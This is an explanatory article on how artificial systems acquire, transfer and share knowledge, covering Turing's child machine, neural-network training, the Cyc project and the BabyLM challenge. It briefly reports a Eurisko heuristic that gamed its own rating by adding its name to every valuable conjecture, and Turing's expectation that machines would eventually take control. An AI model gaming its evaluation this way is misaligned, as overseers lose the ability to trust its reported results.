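# Teaching machines or programming their knowledge: how artificial systems acquire, transfer and share what they know

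## What is the difference between educating a machine and programming its knowledge?

Artificial systems get their knowledge of the world in two main ways. People can write it in as facts and rules in a formal language, which a program then searches and reasons over. Or engineers can build a program that learns by changing in response to data, feedback or a teacher, and can then use facts that nobody entered one by one. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, rely almost wholly on learning. For several decades, though, many researchers hoped to succeed by writing knowledge in, and one project, Cyc, set out to enter human common sense by hand.

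### Turing's child machine

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing compared educating a machine with programming its knowledge. The paper is best known for the imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in typed conversation. In the last section, Turing considered how to build a machine that could play the game well. He guessed that it would need a store of at most about a billion binary digits. He produced about a thousand digits of program a day, and he wanted a faster method because he reckoned that sixty people working at that pace might take fifty years to finish the job, even if they never had to throw anything away.

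Turing's alternative was to write a program for a child's mind and educate it. He thought an adult mind came from its initial state at birth, education, and experience other than education. The programmer would need to supply only the initial state. Turing compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". He presented this as a hope, and researchers still dispute how much structure a learner needs at the start. He did not expect the first design to work. The experimenter would teach one child machine, see how well it learned, then try another. This process would resemble evolution through mutation but be faster, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can choose a change that might fix it.

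Turing proposed teaching the machine partly by reward and punishment. The designer would build it so that a punishment signal made whatever had just happened less likely to recur, and a reward signal made it more likely. But if the teacher has no other way to communicate, the information reaching the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. A child who had to discover the text of the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit many times before finishing. Turing therefore wanted the machine to have "unemotional" channels as well, through which the teacher could give it orders in a symbolic language.

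Turing left open how simple the child machine should be. One option was to build in a complete system of logical inference. The machine's store would then consist largely of definitions and propositions, each with a status such as established fact, conjecture or statement from an authority. Suppose the teacher says, "Do your homework now." The machine records as a fact that the teacher said this. It already holds the proposition that everything the teacher says is true, so it derives the command as established. It is built to act on established commands, so it starts the homework. Such a machine has a knowledge base (a store of assertions that a program can search and reason over) that a teacher can add to. Education and programming were therefore never fully separate, even in the text that proposed the child machine.

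Education can be a roundabout form of programming. In a 1951 talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing pointed out that a designer could easily arrange a machine's experiences so that they built up a structure the designer had intended all along. He called this a gross form of cheating, almost as bad as hiding a man inside the machine. To rule it out, he imagined a schoolmaster who didn't know in detail how the machine worked. A separate mechanic could repair the machine, or return it to an earlier state and ask for the lessons again, but could take no part in the teaching. On this view, a teacher changes the machine only through its experience, while a programmer puts the result in place directly.

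A drawback of educating a machine is that the teacher will often be, as Turing put it in the 1950 paper, "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict the machine's behaviour to some extent. Turing contrasted this with ordinary computing, where the programmer wants a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment. Drechsler and Plump (2026), in *Formal Raising*, a proposal to train AI systems under machine-checkable ethical rules, read this remark as anticipating a central difficulty with modern systems, which developers guide from outside and only partly understand inside.

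Turing's own attempts to teach a machine had little success. In a 1948 report, *Intelligent Machinery*, he had suggested that the infant cortex is an "unorganized machine" which training organises. According to Diane Proudfoot's *Child machines* (2017), he tried the idea on a machine with an incomplete program. A "pain" signal cancelled tentative lines of the program and a "pleasure" signal made them permanent. He had no suitable computer, so he used "paper machines", people who carried out the rules with pencil and paper. The machine learned so slowly that he was disappointed. Others had more success with smaller aims. Anthony Oettinger's shopping program, which ran on a Cambridge computer in 1951, learned which simulated shops stocked which goods and could later go straight to the right shop.

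### One fact, stored two ways

ConceptNet, a knowledge base of everyday facts, records that a glass can hold liquid as a readable assertion with three parts, "a glass", "UsedFor" and "holding liquid". It lists the user names of the five volunteers who contributed the assertion and gives it a score of 4.0. The assertion that a glass is for drinking has fourteen contributors and a score of 7.21. DICE's page on *cup* shows an assertion taken from ConceptNet, "be used to hold liquid you plan to drink", with near neighbours such as "hold drink" and a similarity score for each.

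Anyone can read such an entry, trace it to its contributors and correct it. A program can also combine it with other entries, for example to infer that a cup can hold coffee because coffee is a liquid and a cup holds liquid. But somebody had to type the fact in, and a program that only matches strings will not recognise "hold drink" as nearly the same thing.

A neural network stores nothing of this kind. It consists of layers of simple units, and the connections between units have adjustable strengths, which engineers call weights or parameters. Suppose the training text includes "She poured the tea into the cup." The network receives everything before the last word, turns it into lists of numbers, multiplies and adds these using its weights, layer after layer, and produces a probability for every word in its vocabulary. (Real models work with fragments of words.) The training program then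 compares this output with the word that really came next. A common measure of the error is

E = −ln p,

where p is the probability the network gave to "cup". If p was 0.1, the error is about 2.3; if p was 0.5, it is about 0.7; at p = 1 it would be zero. The program next calculates, for each weight w, how E would change if w rose slightly, and moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers E:

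new w = old w − η × ∂E/∂w,

where η sets the size of the step. Training repeats this over an immense number of examples.

After training on enough sentences about tea, spills and washing-up, the network is more likely to complete "the cup was full of" with "coffee" than with "gravel", even though no step in the procedure writes down "cups hold liquid". The fact has become a tendency to respond in certain ways, and it depends on many weights that also serve other purposes.

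Researchers have begun to measure how scattered such dispositions are, mostly with facts about named people and places. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, studied how two mid-sized models complete prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". At selected layers, they replaced the model's internal values with those from a matching prompt about Bill Gates, to see which layers the model could do without and still answer "German". Recall usually needed several layers, often with gaps between them. The models could also recall most facts through at least one other set of layers.

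In a good knowledge base, every query about France's capital draws on the same entry, but a language model may not have a single store for each fact, even a distributed one. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) tested this in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*. They followed 230 facts through successive training snapshots of an open model and asked for each fact in six formats, including open questions, multiple choice and true-or-false statements. If all formats drew on one store, a fact that the model could produce in one format should also have appeared in any other format the model could already handle. In 47.9% of the 1,031 cases that could test this prediction, the fact did not appear when predicted. The figure for a larger model was 50.3%, or 33.5% under a stricter standard for counting a fact as learned. In other models, Elhelo and colleagues found small sets of components whose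 removal damaged a fact in one format but left it largely intact in the others. An engineer who deletes a fact as the answer to an open question may therefore leave it available as a multiple-choice answer.

Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) report contrary evidence in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, where they looked for single units that respond to one well-known person or place. In the model Qwen2.5-7B, suppressing the unit for Barack Obama cut the model's score for recalling facts about him from 1.0 to 0.123 and barely affected its recall about Donald Trump. They found the same kind of selective loss for 131 of the 200 names they tried. The effects were weaker in the other six models. Yona and colleagues also describe these units as access points to knowledge, so the facts themselves could still be stored in many places.

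### When the learning happens

Developers train a language model in stages, and the word "learning" covers all of them. The first and by far the largest stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict a huge body of text or other data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but is not yet adapted to a particular use.

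Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as radiological images, and changes the weights again. Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which they reward desirable outputs and penalise undesirable ones, much like the pleasure and pain keys that Turing wanted to give the schoolmaster. His point about "Casabianca" helps explain why developers do not start with reinforcement learning. A reward may convey only a yes or a no, whereas each word of pretraining text singles out one continuation from tens of thousands.

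In-context learning does not change a model's weights. A user might paste in a museum's description of a cup with a hole drilled in its base and ask whether the cup would hold tea. A capable model can use the description to answer no, but the information is available only while it stays in the model's input. In-context learning can still be more flexible than fine-tuning. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which fine-tuning a model on "A is B" did not teach it "B is A", and fine-tuning generalised substantially worse than in-context learning on reversals and syllogisms. It also cites reports that models learn new facts slowly through fine-tuning and may begin to invent others.

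The order of training also differs from that of schooling. Drechsler and Plump note that today's models gain broad abilities in pretraining and receive most of their behavioural guidance afterwards. A proposal called model raising would teach values from the start.

### Acquisition, transfer and sharing

Imagine a household robot that handles crockery and learns that cracked cups leak. It has acquired knowledge, and acquisition means getting knowledge from the world or from a teacher. If the manufacturer copies the robot's weights into a new robot, that is transfer, the passing of knowledge from one system to another. Now imagine a thousand robots in a thousand kitchens, each meeting different vessels, and a manufacturer that combines what they have all learned into one update for every robot. That is sharing: several systems pool their knowledge, and each can gain from the experience of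 the rest. (Machine-learning papers often use "transfer" in another sense, for one system's use of old learning on a new task.)

How a system acquires its knowledge matters for safety. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges that developers poorly understand the inner workings of their models. They may therefore release a system without knowing everything it has learned.

Developers can transfer what a model knows without copying its weights. In distillation, they train a "student" model on the outputs of a more powerful "teacher" model, so the same training counts as transfer by the teacher and acquisition by the student. Transfer matters for safety because it can carry a capability beyond its developer's control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that distillation can spread advanced capabilities even from closed models, and that nobody can recall a model's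 weights once they have been publicly released.

Turing thought sharing knowledge played a large part in human intelligence. Sterrett's *Turing and the Integration of Human and Machine Intelligence* highlights Turing's 1948 claim that an isolated person develops no intellectual power, and that the human community as a whole searches for new techniques. By 1951 he had extended the idea to machines, saying that they would not die and could sharpen their wits by conversing with one another, so people should expect them to take control at some stage. Sharing between machines matters for safety because an error or dangerous skill that one system picks up can spread, unexamined, to every system that shares knowledge with it.

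## How far did hand-coded knowledge get?

The largest attempt to write common sense into a machine began in 1984, when the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat started the Cyc project at MCC, a research consortium in Austin, Texas. Lenat had spent the previous decade trying to build programs that could make discoveries by themselves. He turned to hand-coding because those programs kept running out of things to discover.

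### Why Lenat put hand-coding first

AM, short for Automated Mathematician, was Lenat's doctoral project of 1976. It applied a few hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb, to about a hundred simple mathematical concepts, and Lenat gave it no particular result to aim for. In *Cyc* (2025), a long and critical history, Liu gives an example: if a test almost never comes out true, try a looser one. Two collections are rarely equal, so the rule leads to asking whether they have the same length, which is a step towards the idea of number. AM got as far as prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above two is the sum of two primes). It then got stuck in elementary arithmetic and halted because no remaining task scored highly enough to be worth doing.

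Lenat blamed the fixed supply of heuristics, so his next program, Eurisko, could write new heuristics and rate them. Its best-known success was winning a 1981 tournament for the space-war game Traveller. Most entrants brought about 20 huge ships, while Eurisko's fleet had 96, most of them slow, heavily armoured and armed with small missiles. Lenat gave himself 60% of the credit because he had reviewed each night's results in the morning and removed the bad rules. One rule had climbed almost to the top of the ratings by adding its own name to the list of discoverers of every valuable conjecture. Eventually, Eurisko stopped making new discoveries too.

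In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987) thought both programs probably had enough methods but too little knowledge to apply them to. A learner attaches new knowledge to what it already has, so one that starts with very little learns slowly. (Edward Feigenbaum, of Stanford, was a pioneer of expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules to a narrow problem.)

Expert systems led some AI researchers to conclude that knowledge mattered more than clever reasoning. Dendral, a Stanford program, worked out the structure of molecules from instrument readings. The formula C20H43N has 42,867,912 conceivable arrangements of atoms. Rules about chemical bonding cut these to 14,715,814, and two further sets of chemical knowledge reduced them to 1,074,648. Rules for interpreting magnetic-resonance data then left only one.

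But expert systems were brittle outside their specialties. A program for diagnosing skin disease might conclude that a ten-year-old car with reddish spots had measles. A human engineer facing an unfamiliar circuit can fall back on general electronics or an analogy with leaking pipes. Lenat and Feigenbaum therefore proposed that intelligent behaviour in new situations needs very broad knowledge, including the things people never bother to tell one another.

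Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, argued that a machine could not simply learn this knowledge by reading, because it would need the same knowledge to understand the text. In "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence," "they" means the police, but if "feared" is changed to "advocated," "they" means the demonstrators. He held that statistics about which words occur together would not settle such cases, whereas anyone who knows a little about police and demonstrators settles them at once.

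So people first had to write a stock of knowledge for the program. The plan had three stages. People would code a broad knowledge base by hand, at a roughly constant rate. The program would learn by reading, very slowly at first but faster as it knew more, until it gained knowledge faster than people could add it by hand. Once it had reached the limits of what humanity knew, it would have to continue learning by experiment and discovery.

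Lenat and Feigenbaum estimated the stock of knowledge at under a million "frames", each a record of one concept and its properties. One estimate assumed 30,000 encyclopedia articles at 30 frames each, or 900,000 frames. Another, from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, assumed four lasting memories an hour over the 200,000 hours from birth to age 21, or 800,000. Lenat and Feigenbaum expected the first stage to take about a decade, two person-centuries of work and $50 million. Reading might take another decade, after which they expected the system to have human breadth and depth of knowledge.

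They called the evidence for the importance of knowledge overwhelming, the basis for the three stages moderate, and the evidence that anyone could finish by 2000 suggestive. Privately, Lenat was even less confident. In *Doug Lenat*, a short profile, he speaks of a "2-10% chance" of changing how the world works, and says that a person who gets such a chance should take it.

The argument was weakest where it generalized from AM and Eurisko to learning as a whole. Both programs searched for discoveries by applying rules to a small set of concepts, and neither had a large body of data to learn from. That they ran out of discoveries is therefore weak evidence about what a program might learn from billions of sentences. Lenat and Feigenbaum considered the alternative only to mock it, including "If only our neural net were big enough" in a list of unrealistic wishes. They replied more convincingly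 to the objection that children seem to start from nothing, arguing that evolution has already shaped a newborn's brain and senses for learning about the world.

### How Cyc works

The team began with an encyclopedia, looking less for the facts it stated than for what each writer had assumed the reader already knew. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) gives the example "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet." A reader knows that the horse's head was wet, because horses have heads and barns do not. The person entering the knowledge would write down that horses have heads, then generalise this as far as it would still usually hold, perhaps to "animals have heads". Further rules specified that an animal has one head, keeps it for life, and does not share it with another animal. Other rules cover the use of household objects. *One Genius'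 Lonely Crusade to Teach a Computer Common Sense* (2016), a magazine profile of Lenat, mentions a rule that when drinking coffee, you hold the cup with the open end up.

Generalising saved Cyc's builders from writing a vast number of separate rules. Recording that no moose is a mouse, and likewise for every other pair among the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing, would take on the order of a hundred million rules. The builders instead connected Cyc to the standard biological classification and added one rule: assume that two groups have no members in common unless one falls under the other.

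The first version stored knowledge in frames, with a slot for each property. This proved too limited, and by the late 1980s the team had moved to its own logical language, CycL. CycL can express the difference between "every Swede has a king" and "every Swede has a mother". The two look alike in English, but all Swedes have the same king, and not all have the same mother. CycL can also express statements about other statements, and about what one person believes another person wants.

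Every assertion in Cyc belongs to at least one context, which Cyc's builders call a microtheory. Lenat's 1995 article includes the rule that you can usually see people's noses but not their hearts. The rule fails in total darkness, and part of it fails during heart surgery. The team placed it in a context whose assumptions include healthy people and adequate light, so that the rule didn't have to list every exception. An assertion about darkness goes into another context, where it doesn't contradict the rule. Similarly, Cyc can list several Jedi in its *Star Wars* context and report none in the real world. Contexts also inherit from one another, so rules about hockey apply in Canadian professional hockey without anyone entering them again. By 2023 Cyc had about 10,000 named contexts.

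Within a context, almost every rule is true only by default. In Lenat and Marcus's example, Fred is a Spaniard who lives in Vitoria. Most Spaniards speak mainly Spanish at home, which is an argument that Fred does too. But in the example, most residents of Vitoria speak mainly Basque. Cyc gives priority to the more specific argument and concludes that Fred speaks Basque. Earlier versions attached a numerical certainty to each rule. Lenat dropped the numbers because nobody knew the real values, and because dozens of people were adjusting the fourth or fifth decimal place to make one rule override another.

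Lenat and Marcus also work through a whole inference. A person, p, sees their daughter, d, take her first step, in an event, e. Is p smiling? Nothing in the description mentions a smile, but Cyc can reach one from six general rules:

1. A daughter is one's child, so p is the parent of d.
2. People love their children. In logic, (∀x)(∀y)((is-a(x, Person) ∧ parent(x, y)) ⇒ loves(x, y)). So loves(p, d).
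3. Anyone who sees an event knows who is acting and what they are doing, so p knows that d is walking.
4. A person's first step is a significant accomplishment, and d has never walked before, so d has accomplished something significant.
5. It makes people happy to learn that someone they love has accomplished something significant, so p is happy.
6. People smile when something makes them happy, so expressionDuring(p, e, Smiling).

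To prove that p is smiling, the program assumes that p is *not* smiling and combines rules until it reaches a contradiction, which shows that the assumption is false. It also uses this chain of steps to answer the question "Why?", and each rule in the chain carries a record of where it came from.

The result is an argument rather than a proof, because parents do not always smile. Lenat and Marcus acknowledge that long chains of usually-true steps can lead to error, and they report that Cyc often produces arguments a hundred steps long. If each step held 99% of the time, independently of the others, a chain of six would hold about 94% of the time, but a chain of a hundred only about 37%.

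Speed was the other difficulty. The software entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram thinks Lenat at first saw the search for correct inferences as the main problem. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, Wolfram (2023) agrees with Lenat that AI needs a great deal of built-in knowledge, and treats how to encode and use it as a separate question. The more a logical language can express, the longer a program takes to reason in it. Most builders of such systems chose a simpler language. Lenat kept the rich one and added shortcuts, so Cyc stores the same assertion in several forms, each suited to a specialised reasoner. One reasoner balances chemical equations. Another handles relations that chain together, such as location, and works out all the chains in advance, so Cyc can look up whether Austin is in the Milky Way in a single step.

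Cyc had 20 of these reasoners by 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023. When a question arrives, the fastest reasoner that can make progress on it goes first, and the others then try what remains. Cyc also used to have a general theorem prover as a last resort. Lenat noticed that more than a million queries in a row had reached the prover and timed out. The team switched it off around 2013, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster.

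### What it cost

By 1995 Lenat's team had spent about 100 person-years on Cyc, half the labour forecast in 1987. The knowledge base held roughly a million hand-written axioms and 100,000 concepts. Lenat expected reading and machine learning to take over from hand-coding soon, and wrote that his hopes for the next ten years were "very high".

Liu puts the whole project at 30 million assertions, $200 million and 2,000 person-years. That is ten times the labour and four times the money, unadjusted for inflation, that Lenat and Feigenbaum predicted for the first stage. Lenat and Marcus also give 2,000 person-years, but describe the knowledge base only as "tens of millions" of assertions. *One Genius' Lonely Crusade to Teach a Computer Common Sense* reported 15 million rules in 2016, and Liu cites a company figure of more than 25 million for 2021.

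These counts are a poor measure of what Cyc contains. Lenat called the exact number of assertions a red herring in 1995, since one good generalisation can replace a million particular rules. Some assertions were also much harder to enter than others. Around 1990 the team estimated 80 minutes for each common-sense rule, including discussion and testing. According to Liu, analysts who later used Cyc to record facts about terrorist groups could enter up to 100 assertions an hour.

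If the handover had begun, new knowledge should have become much cheaper to add. Liu estimates that an assertion cost about $5 between 1990 and 2010 and about 70 cents after 2015. Part of that fall may be the acceleration Lenat hoped for, but Liu suspects it happened because the later assertions came largely from commercial customers. Written business rules are easier to formalise than unwritten common knowledge, such as facts about heads and barns. He adds that a sevenfold improvement over thirty years looks much like the ordinary gain from practice in any industry.

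### What customers got

When the consortium wound down, Lenat moved the project to Cycorp, a company he formed in 1995. Liu estimates that about half of Cycorp's funding before 2010 came from military and intelligence agencies. One of its products, a database covering more than 2,000 terrorists and 6,500 attacks, ran from 2004 to 2008. Analysts could query it in a restricted form of English.

In 2016 Lenat declared Cyc more or less done, apart from specialised knowledge for particular industries, and began marketing it through a new company, Lucid. Goldman Sachs used Cyc to monitor its computer systems. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes work with the Cleveland Clinic, an American hospital group, to find patients for clinical studies. A doctor could type "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window" (a heart operation)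 and was supposed to get the right patients and the reasoning used to select them. Lucid was also working with banks on problems such as insider dealing.

Cyc's use at the Cleveland Clinic is the best evidence that a general stock of knowledge helps with specialized work. Lenat said in a 2019 talk that the project needed 120,000 new assertions, about 0.5% of the knowledge base, and that 95% of the assertions Cyc used to answer the doctors' questions were already there. If so, the years spent on common sense saved a great deal of work on cardiology. But these are Lenat's own figures, and no outsider seems to have checked them.

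Lenat and Marcus describe a second project with the clinic, in which researchers had found statistical links between patients' mutations and their diseases, most of them noise. Cyc looked for a chain of causes that could explain each link. In one case, about ten steps led from a mutation to disrupted bone turnover and so to early osteoporosis. The chain also predicted slightly raised vitamin D, which the researchers could check in the patients' records. The explicit steps were useful because each was a claim that somebody could test. Lenat and Marcus do not report how many such chains passed the test.

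Liu found that every known commercial use of Cyc relied on standard techniques for building expert systems, linking databases or retrieving information, much like services that Oracle and IBM already sold. He found no sign that Cyc's common sense gave Cycorp an edge over its competitors.

### Failure or unfinished work?

Liu concludes that Cyc failed. Lenat built it so that a machine could learn by reading and then by experiment, but it reached neither stage. The target also changed. In 1987 Lenat and Feigenbaum thought that under a million frames would be enough for a marked improvement. By 2001, according to Liu, Lenat expected Cyc to match what a typical person knows once it reached 100 million assertions, which he forecast for 2007. In 2015, with about 15 million assertions entered, he said that the knowledge base was 95% complete. Lenat and Feigenbaum had insisted that AI advances only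 through experiments that can prove researchers wrong, but an experiment cannot easily do that if its threshold keeps changing.

Cycorp also didn't publish results that might have settled the matter another way. Liu found that Cyc had never taken part in a public benchmark, a standard test researchers use to compare systems. In a 2015 article that Liu quotes, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis similarly complained that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of what Cyc contained or could do. Marcus was sympathetic to the logical approach, and in 2023 he joined Lenat to defend it.

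Their 2023 paper lists 16 abilities that a trustworthy general AI should have, and claims that language models struggle with most of them. The clearest advantage they claim for Cyc is that it can show every step behind an answer and the source of every rule. They also say it handles words like "every" and "some" exactly, as well as nested beliefs such as what Ukraine hopes the United States believes. Cyc can withdraw a conclusion when it receives new information, weigh arguments on both sides of a question, and keep track of the context in which a statement holds. The list also includes reasoning by analogy, a model of what the other person knows, and ethical principles that anyone affected can inspect.

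Cyc's explanations are a strong argument for hand-coded knowledge, because the trace it prints is the computation that produced the answer. A language model's explanation is more generated text, which may have little to do with how the model reached its answer. A trace also helps people fix errors. Cyc once concluded that a melted bronze statue would still be a statue, because it had a rule that bronze stays bronze whether solid or liquid, but no rule that a statue must keep its shape. People could find the missing rule and add it, but only after they ran into the problem, and nobody knows how many such gaps remain.

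For most of the other abilities, the paper shows that Cyc has suitable machinery, but not how often that machinery gives the right answer. The evidence against language models is largely individual mistakes by 2023 chatbots, such as ChatGPT's claim that there was no way to know whether Romeo dies during *Romeo and Juliet*. Lenat and Marcus did not ask both kinds of system the same questions and count the errors.

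Lenat and Marcus acknowledge that Cyc's knowledge is often not broad or deep enough, that it is often too slow, and that it understands English less well than ChatGPT did. The last shortcoming is the most damaging to the original plan, because Lenat had argued that a machine could not learn to read until people had given it a large stock of common sense. By 2023, language models that had learned by predicting text, without being given such a stock, handled English better than Cyc. Lenat and Marcus could reply that answering fluently is not the same as understanding, and their paper recommends combining the two approaches. This differs from the 1987 proposal, in which hand-coded knowledge would make learning possible.

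Lenat died in 2023, within weeks of finishing the paper. Cycorp has continued without him, and Liu describes it as financially stable and supported entirely by commercial work since 2016. In 2025 he saw no sign that Cyc had begun to learn by itself. Cycorp has never released the full knowledge base, and in 2017 it withdrew OpenCyc, the free portion. Lenat had often said that the source code of two older programs, AM and Eurisko, was lost, but both were found in his old files at Stanford after the password protection was lifted following his death.

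## How much can a machine learn from a child's share of experience?

Language models learned to read without Lenat's stock of hand-written common sense, but they needed far more words than any child hears. In *Bigger is not always better*, Wilcox, Hu and colleagues (2025) estimate that a child hears about 3 to 7 million words a year. By the age of 12, when a child's grammar is adult-like in many respects, the total is no more than about 100 million words. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on up to 15 trillion tokens (words and fragments of words), roughly 150,000 times as much.

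Engineers want to close this gap because training on trillions of words is expensive, and many languages and specialist fields lack that much text. The gap also bears on an old dispute in linguistics. Since the 1960s, Noam Chomsky and others have argued that children must be born with limits on which grammars they consider, because the sentences they hear fit many grammars, yet they reliably arrive at the right one. Linguists call this the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument. If a network with no built-in grammar learned the same rules from the same amount of language, such limits would not be necessary, though children might still have them. Llama 3 cannot provide this evidence because it has seen far more examples than a child, and its training text may well include linguistics textbooks that discuss the disputed constructions.

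### A hundred million words

The BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition that began in 2023, asks researchers to train language models on the number of words a child hears. The limit is 100 million words in the "Strict" track and 10 million in "Strict-Small". A child hears 10 million words in about one and a half to three years.

The organisers supply a corpus, though entrants may use their own. The 2025 version had about 29 million words from CHILDES, a collection of transcribed conversations with young children. Another 26 million came from children's stories, 20 million from film subtitles, 15 million from Simple English Wikipedia, and 9 million from conversations between adults.

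BLiMP, the main grammar test, consists of pairs of sentences like "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". A model passes a pair if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. GLUE and SuperGLUE mostly test meaning, for example whether "Three tall boys are playing soccer" implies "Some boys play sports", and entrants fine-tune their models for each task. The 2023 round also included MSGS, which tests whether a model tends to follow linguistic or superficial rules. Researchers fine-tune the model on sentences that fit both a linguistic rule (the sentence has an irregular past tense) and a superficial one (it contains a particular word). They then test it on sentences that fit only one of the rules. A score of 1 means the model always followed the linguistic rule, and −1 means it always followed the superficial one.

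Entrants submitted 162 models in 2023, and ELC-BERT won both tracks. Trained on 100 million words, it scored 85% on BLiMP, against 84% for Llama 2, which has 70 billion parameters and a much larger training corpus. The best entry was only a few percentage points below human performance. ELC-BERT also scored 0.47 on MSGS, against 0.26 for Llama 2. On GLUE it scored lower than Llama 2, 78% against 84%, even though it was fine-tuned for the tasks and Llama 2 was only given examples in its input. Trained on 10 million words, ELC-BERT still scored 80% on BLiMP and 74% on GLUE.

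Wilcox and colleagues also looked separately at the constructions from poverty-of-the-stimulus debates, such as the change of word order that turns a statement into a question. The entries did about as well on these as on the rest of BLiMP. This is evidence against the claim that no learner could pick up such patterns from the amount of language a child encounters without an innate grammar.

However, ELC-BERT went through its 100 million words more than 450 times during training, for a total of over 45 billion words. The small version went through its 10 million words more than 2,000 times. When Wilcox and colleagues retrained the model with only 20 passes, its scores fell slightly and it no longer stood out from the other leading entries. A model could therefore learn much of English grammar without hundreds of passes, but part of the winning architecture's lead came from them.

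GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner, learned both to predict the next word and to fill in words hidden within a passage. Models that made more passes over their data again did better that year, so for 2025 the organisers capped total exposure, counting repeats, at 1 billion words in Strict and 100 million in Strict-Small. They also began scoring how closely models resembled people. One test checked whether the words a model gave low probability were the ones that slowed human readers. Another compared the order in which models and children learned words.

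The cap made progress harder to find. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best Strict entry scored 58.4 on the language tasks, while the organisers' best retrained version of GPT-BERT scored 63.0. (The 2025 and 2023 averages cover different tests, so they are not comparable.) But in Strict-Small, one entry beat GPT-BERT on language by 58.3 to 57.3, and another scored 31.5 for human-likeness, against 19.8 for the best baseline.

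### What helped, and what did not

Curriculum learning, which usually means training on easy examples before hard ones, was the most popular approach in both 2023 and 2025. Entrants have sorted text by sentence length, variety of vocabulary and grammatical complexity. In 2023 curriculum learning brought only marginal gains, and one team that tried several curricula found none that improved results across the tests. Changes to the architecture or the training objective helped more, and most of the 2025 winners relied on them.

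But these results count mainly against orderings that people choose in advance. In *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning*, Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) report that orderings based on the model's own responses have a substantial effect. The 2025 Strict-Small winner on language tasks did something similar by hiding words more often when it predicted them poorly.

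The 2025 round also added an interaction track, in which models could learn from a teacher. The teacher was a larger language model from an approved list, such as an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. It could correct the student's writing, comment on it, score it, or write new text in response. The student could see at most 100 million words, including the teacher's, and write at most 100 million itself. To prevent distillation, the rules barred the student from accessing the teacher's weights, internal values or the probabilities it gave to possible words.

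In the organisers' version, the student continued a passage and the teacher rewrote the continuation to improve its grammar, coherence and relevance. The student then trained on the corrected text and learned to prefer it to its own attempt. In the winning entry, BLM, the student finished a story, and its reward was the teacher's score for the ending's coherence, readability and creativity.

Turing had expected rewards alone to teach slowly, but here they did as well as corrections, with BLM scoring 54.4 on language and the organisers' version 54.1. Both scored well below GPT-BERT's 63.0. The organisers also trained GPT-2, the same type of network as their student, on the ordinary corpus without a teacher, and it scored 55.4. Feedback may still have made the organisers' student more human-like, since it scored 20.4 on that measure and the untutored GPT-2 scored 17.1. This comparison is only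 suggestive, because the two training procedures differed in other ways.

Pictures have helped even less. In 2023, entries that could use extra kinds of data, including images and sound, tended to do worse than those trained on 10 million words of text. No multimodal entry beat the organisers' baselines in 2024. The only one in 2025 scored 26.7 on the visual tests, about half the baseline's 49.7, and its language score was also lower. The challenge's design may be partly responsible, because it supplied ready-made numerical summaries of images, which could limit what a model learned from them. One team at the 2025 workshop beat the baselines with a model that adjusted, word by word, how much it relied on the image.

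The models are also weak at in-context learning. The organisers had hoped to replace fine-tuning with simple prompts, which would have reduced the computing needed for the tests, but Charpentier and colleagues concluded that models trained on so little data could not learn from prompts reliably. They cite earlier work in which the network components needed for this ability developed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, more than the 1 billion words of exposure the rules allow. In another 2025 workshop paper, models trained on 100 million words were much worse than children at noticing when a speaker broke an ordinary rule of conversation, such as staying relevant.

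All these results are for English. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, the call for papers by Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026), adds a track in which one model learns English, Dutch and Chinese from 100 million words in total. Dutch is close to English and Chinese is distant from both, so researchers can use the track to test whether learning one language helps with another. The organisers have merged the multimodal and interaction tracks into the main ones, partly because few people entered them. They plan to hold the workshop in late October 2026, so the round's overall findings are not yet available.

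### How childlike is the input?

A word limit does not control what kind of text a model is trained on. The 2024 winner divided its training text equally between the BabyLM corpus, educational web pages and Cosmopedia, a collection of machine-written textbooks and stories. Bazin and colleagues calculate that only about 10% of the mixture was speech from sources such as CHILDES, and the 2025 Strict-Small winner on language tasks used none. Machine-written text is a further problem because the model that wrote it had been trained on far more than 100 million words. Even the standard corpus was not especially suitable for children. Researchers found that it contained more toxic and hateful sentences than the text used to train some larger models, and the organisers released a cleaned version for 2026.

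The evidence is mixed on whether adult text made the task easy. *Learning from Child-directed Speech in Two-language Scenarios* (2026) compared models trained on Wikipedia with models trained on child-directed speech, in French and English. Wikipedia was better for tasks about meaning, but child-directed speech improved grammatical judgements when the model learned only one language. Adult text may therefore give a model more knowledge of the world without giving it an unfair advantage in grammar.

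A model trained on text of any kind does not have to find the words in a continuous stream of sound, as children do. Wilcox and colleagues do not think this matters much for claims about syntax. Children have advantages too, since adults point at things, follow a child's gaze and answer when the child speaks.

Repetition is harder to justify, because even under the 2025 rules a model could read everything ten times, whereas a child hears most sentences once. The organisers reply that people can revisit their memories, and there is some evidence that the brain replays experiences. Bazin and colleagues object that this assumes a great deal about how children learn syntax. A memory of a conversation is also a much poorer record than the exact text.

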